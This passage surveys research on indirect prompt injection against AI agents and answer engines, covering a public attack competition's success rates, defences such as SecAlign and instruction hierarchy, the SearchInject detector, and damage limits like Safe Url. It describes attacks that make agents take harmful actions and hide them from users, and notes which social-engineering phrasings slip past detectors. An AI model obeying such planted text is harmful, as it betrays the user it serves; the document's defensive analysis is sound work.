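Most instructions hidden in web pages are crude, so they are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for an email, file or web page that an agent would read while working for a user. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it.

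Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With repeated attempts, participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

The competition bears on search answers only indirectly. It tested agents that used software tools (4.8% attack success), wrote code (2.5%) or operated a computer (3.1%), and none of them wrote cited answers from search results. An answer engine can usually take fewer harmful actions, but adding a brand to a list of recommendations is a much smaller departure from its task than inserting a security flaw into a program.

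Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attempt, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates also count every failed draft, so they may understate the risk from an attacker who tests many drafts in private and publishes the best one. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked at least once, success ranged from 2.5% against Opus to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 of these attacks that had originally worked against Opus had success rates of 44% to 81% across the other models.

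### Separating instructions from data

The simplest way to separate instructions from data is to tell the model that retrieved text is untrusted. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried such a prompt on two small models but couldn't measure a benefit, because they confirmed no successful attacks even with the ordinary prompt. With the warning, one model answered 34 of 90 questions correctly on unaltered pages, down from 36, and the other's accuracy didn't change.

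Stronger methods change the model or its input. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) marks each token as instruction or data by adding a signal to its vector. ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens, so the same word is represented differently in a web page than in a command. DefensiveTokens puts a few optimized tokens in front of the input. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that follows the legitimate instruction.

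In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested all four with 1,168 examples that distinguish three behaviours. In one example, the model has to list the universities mentioned in a text, and someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford is in. A model that replies "California" has obeyed the inserted text. A model that adds Stanford to its list has treated the text as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. An ordinary attack success rate would count the last two as equally good.

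| Llama 3.1 8B with | Obeyed | Treated as data | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 53.6% | 20.3% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 39.6% | 24.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can do two of these things at once, and some outputs fit none of them. On average across the models tested, the defences lowered obedience by between 24 percentage points (ISE) and 50 (SecAlign), but all of them made models ignore the text more often. Commercial models showed a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed in 14.8% of cases and ignored the text in 32.3%, while GPT-5.4 Mini obeyed in 38.4% and ignored it in 10.1%. These obedience rates are much higher than those in the web trials, probably because many of the inserted questions were harmless to answer.

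Ignoring the inserted text is clearly wrong in a translation, which should include everything, but often fine in a search answer, which is selective anyway. But the same caution could make an answer engine drop legitimate instructions, such as a herbicide page's warning not to spray near a pond, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

Hermon and colleagues also calculate when a system should remove a suspicious passage, and get the same break-even rule as Abbas and colleagues do for flagging claims. If following a planted instruction would do four times as much harm as losing a legitimate passage, the system should remove any passage whose chance of being malicious is above $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. If the system can also spend the user's money, and following the instruction would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%. An answer engine and a shopping agent therefore need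 different thresholds.

Part of the trade-off seems to come from how developers train the defences. SecAlign trains a model not to obey inserted text but doesn't train it to keep using that text as data. When Hermon and colleagues also trained the model to use the text rather than ignore it, the share of document-editing tasks in which it ignored inserted text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. It still obeyed the text in fewer than 1% of tasks. The extra training included no editing tasks.

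#### Ranking instructions by origin

A related approach trains a model to prioritize instructions by their source. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called this the instruction hierarchy in 2024. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from web pages and tools comes last. If a page contains an instruction to recommend a product, the model should ignore it because instructions in web pages carry no authority. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is an OpenAI dataset for this kind of training.

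SecAlign uses a simpler version with two levels, trusted instructions and untrusted data, so its results give some idea of what such training can achieve. It almost eliminated obedience to hidden instructions in Hermon and colleagues' test, but that test used fixed text. In the public competition, where people could keep revising their attacks, the open models, including a SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters, were generally less robust than Claude and GPT. Attackers can adapt to any defence they can probe, so tests with fixed attacks tend to overstate protection.

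### Detectors and limits on retrieval

A detector is meant to flag malicious instructions before the model reads them. Simple detectors produce many false alarms, because pages that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases as pages that attempt it. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Common Crawl data for such phrases and confirmed only 43% of the matches. Blocking every match would have removed many security tutorials.

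Detectors also usually miss the more effective attacks, which increasingly resemble the social engineering scammers use on people, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). One example is an email that reads like routine office correspondence and asks the assistant to pass on an employee's details. In a 2025 test, it worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI compares detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

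Zhou and colleagues combine a detector with signs of search spam. Their system, SearchInject, scores each retrieved page as

$$s = \sigma(b + \beta_1 r + \beta_2 a + \beta_3 i + \beta_4 ar + \beta_5 ir)$$

where $r$ is the page's relevance to the query, $a$ measures spam tactics such as repeated keywords or copied text, and $i$ measures how much the page reads like an instruction to a model. The last two terms let both warning signs count differently on highly relevant pages. Training sets the weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. SearchInject withholds pages that score above 0.974 and fills the gaps with the next pages in the ranking.

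The test used 300 scientific claims as queries and four kinds of planted page. With a standard keyword search, a planted page reached the top ten in 94.1% of cases without the filter and 15.8% with it. Across three search methods, the filter reduced this rate by 83.2–83.7%. Ranking quality on unaltered pages barely changed. The filter wrongly withheld about 0.6% of legitimate pages, which would affect roughly one search in 17 if the errors were spread evenly over ten results.

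Both warning signs were useful. Looking only for instructions left planted pages in the top ten in 41.7% of cases, averaged over the three search methods. Looking only for spam tactics lowered this to 14.4% but made the ranking of honest pages much worse. Looking for both gave 14.9%, with almost no loss in ranking quality. Instructions phrased as ordinary questions or friendly conversation were the hardest to catch, and about half of the pages containing them still got through.

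These results measure only how often a planted page reaches the model, so they don't show that the filter prevents wrong answers. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages and two small models, the filter removed 83 of the pages, but there was no clear evidence that either model followed any of the planted instructions even without the filter. All four kinds of planted page were also used in developing the filter, so a new kind might get through more often.

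### Limits on what the system can do

OpenAI no longer expects to stop every attack at the input. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, December 2025). Google takes a similar view. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

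As part of its response, OpenAI keeps training language models to find new attacks on its browser agent and uses the successful ones to retrain the agent, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*.

The other part is to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to OpenAI's 2026 report, an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a way to cause harm through it, such as sending data to an outside website. A feature called Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send out something it learned in the conversation, and if so, asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. Safe Url also covers the searches and page visits of OpenAI's deep research system, so it addresses the kind of leak that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated. OpenAI says such cases are rare because the model usually refuses first, but it gives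 no figures for the refusals or for Safe Url.

Users can limit the damage too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, carefully check its confirmation requests, and give it specific tasks instead of permission to do whatever is needed.

These limits protect the user's data and accounts much better than they protect the answer. An answer engine can ask for approval before it sends an email, but it can't ask the user to approve every sentence that might have come from a planted instruction. A planted recommendation does its harm through the answer itself, which the engine has to produce. Keeping it out depends on the model's training and on measures that limit the influence of any bad page, such as a reranker that drops the page or a voting system that gives it only one vote.
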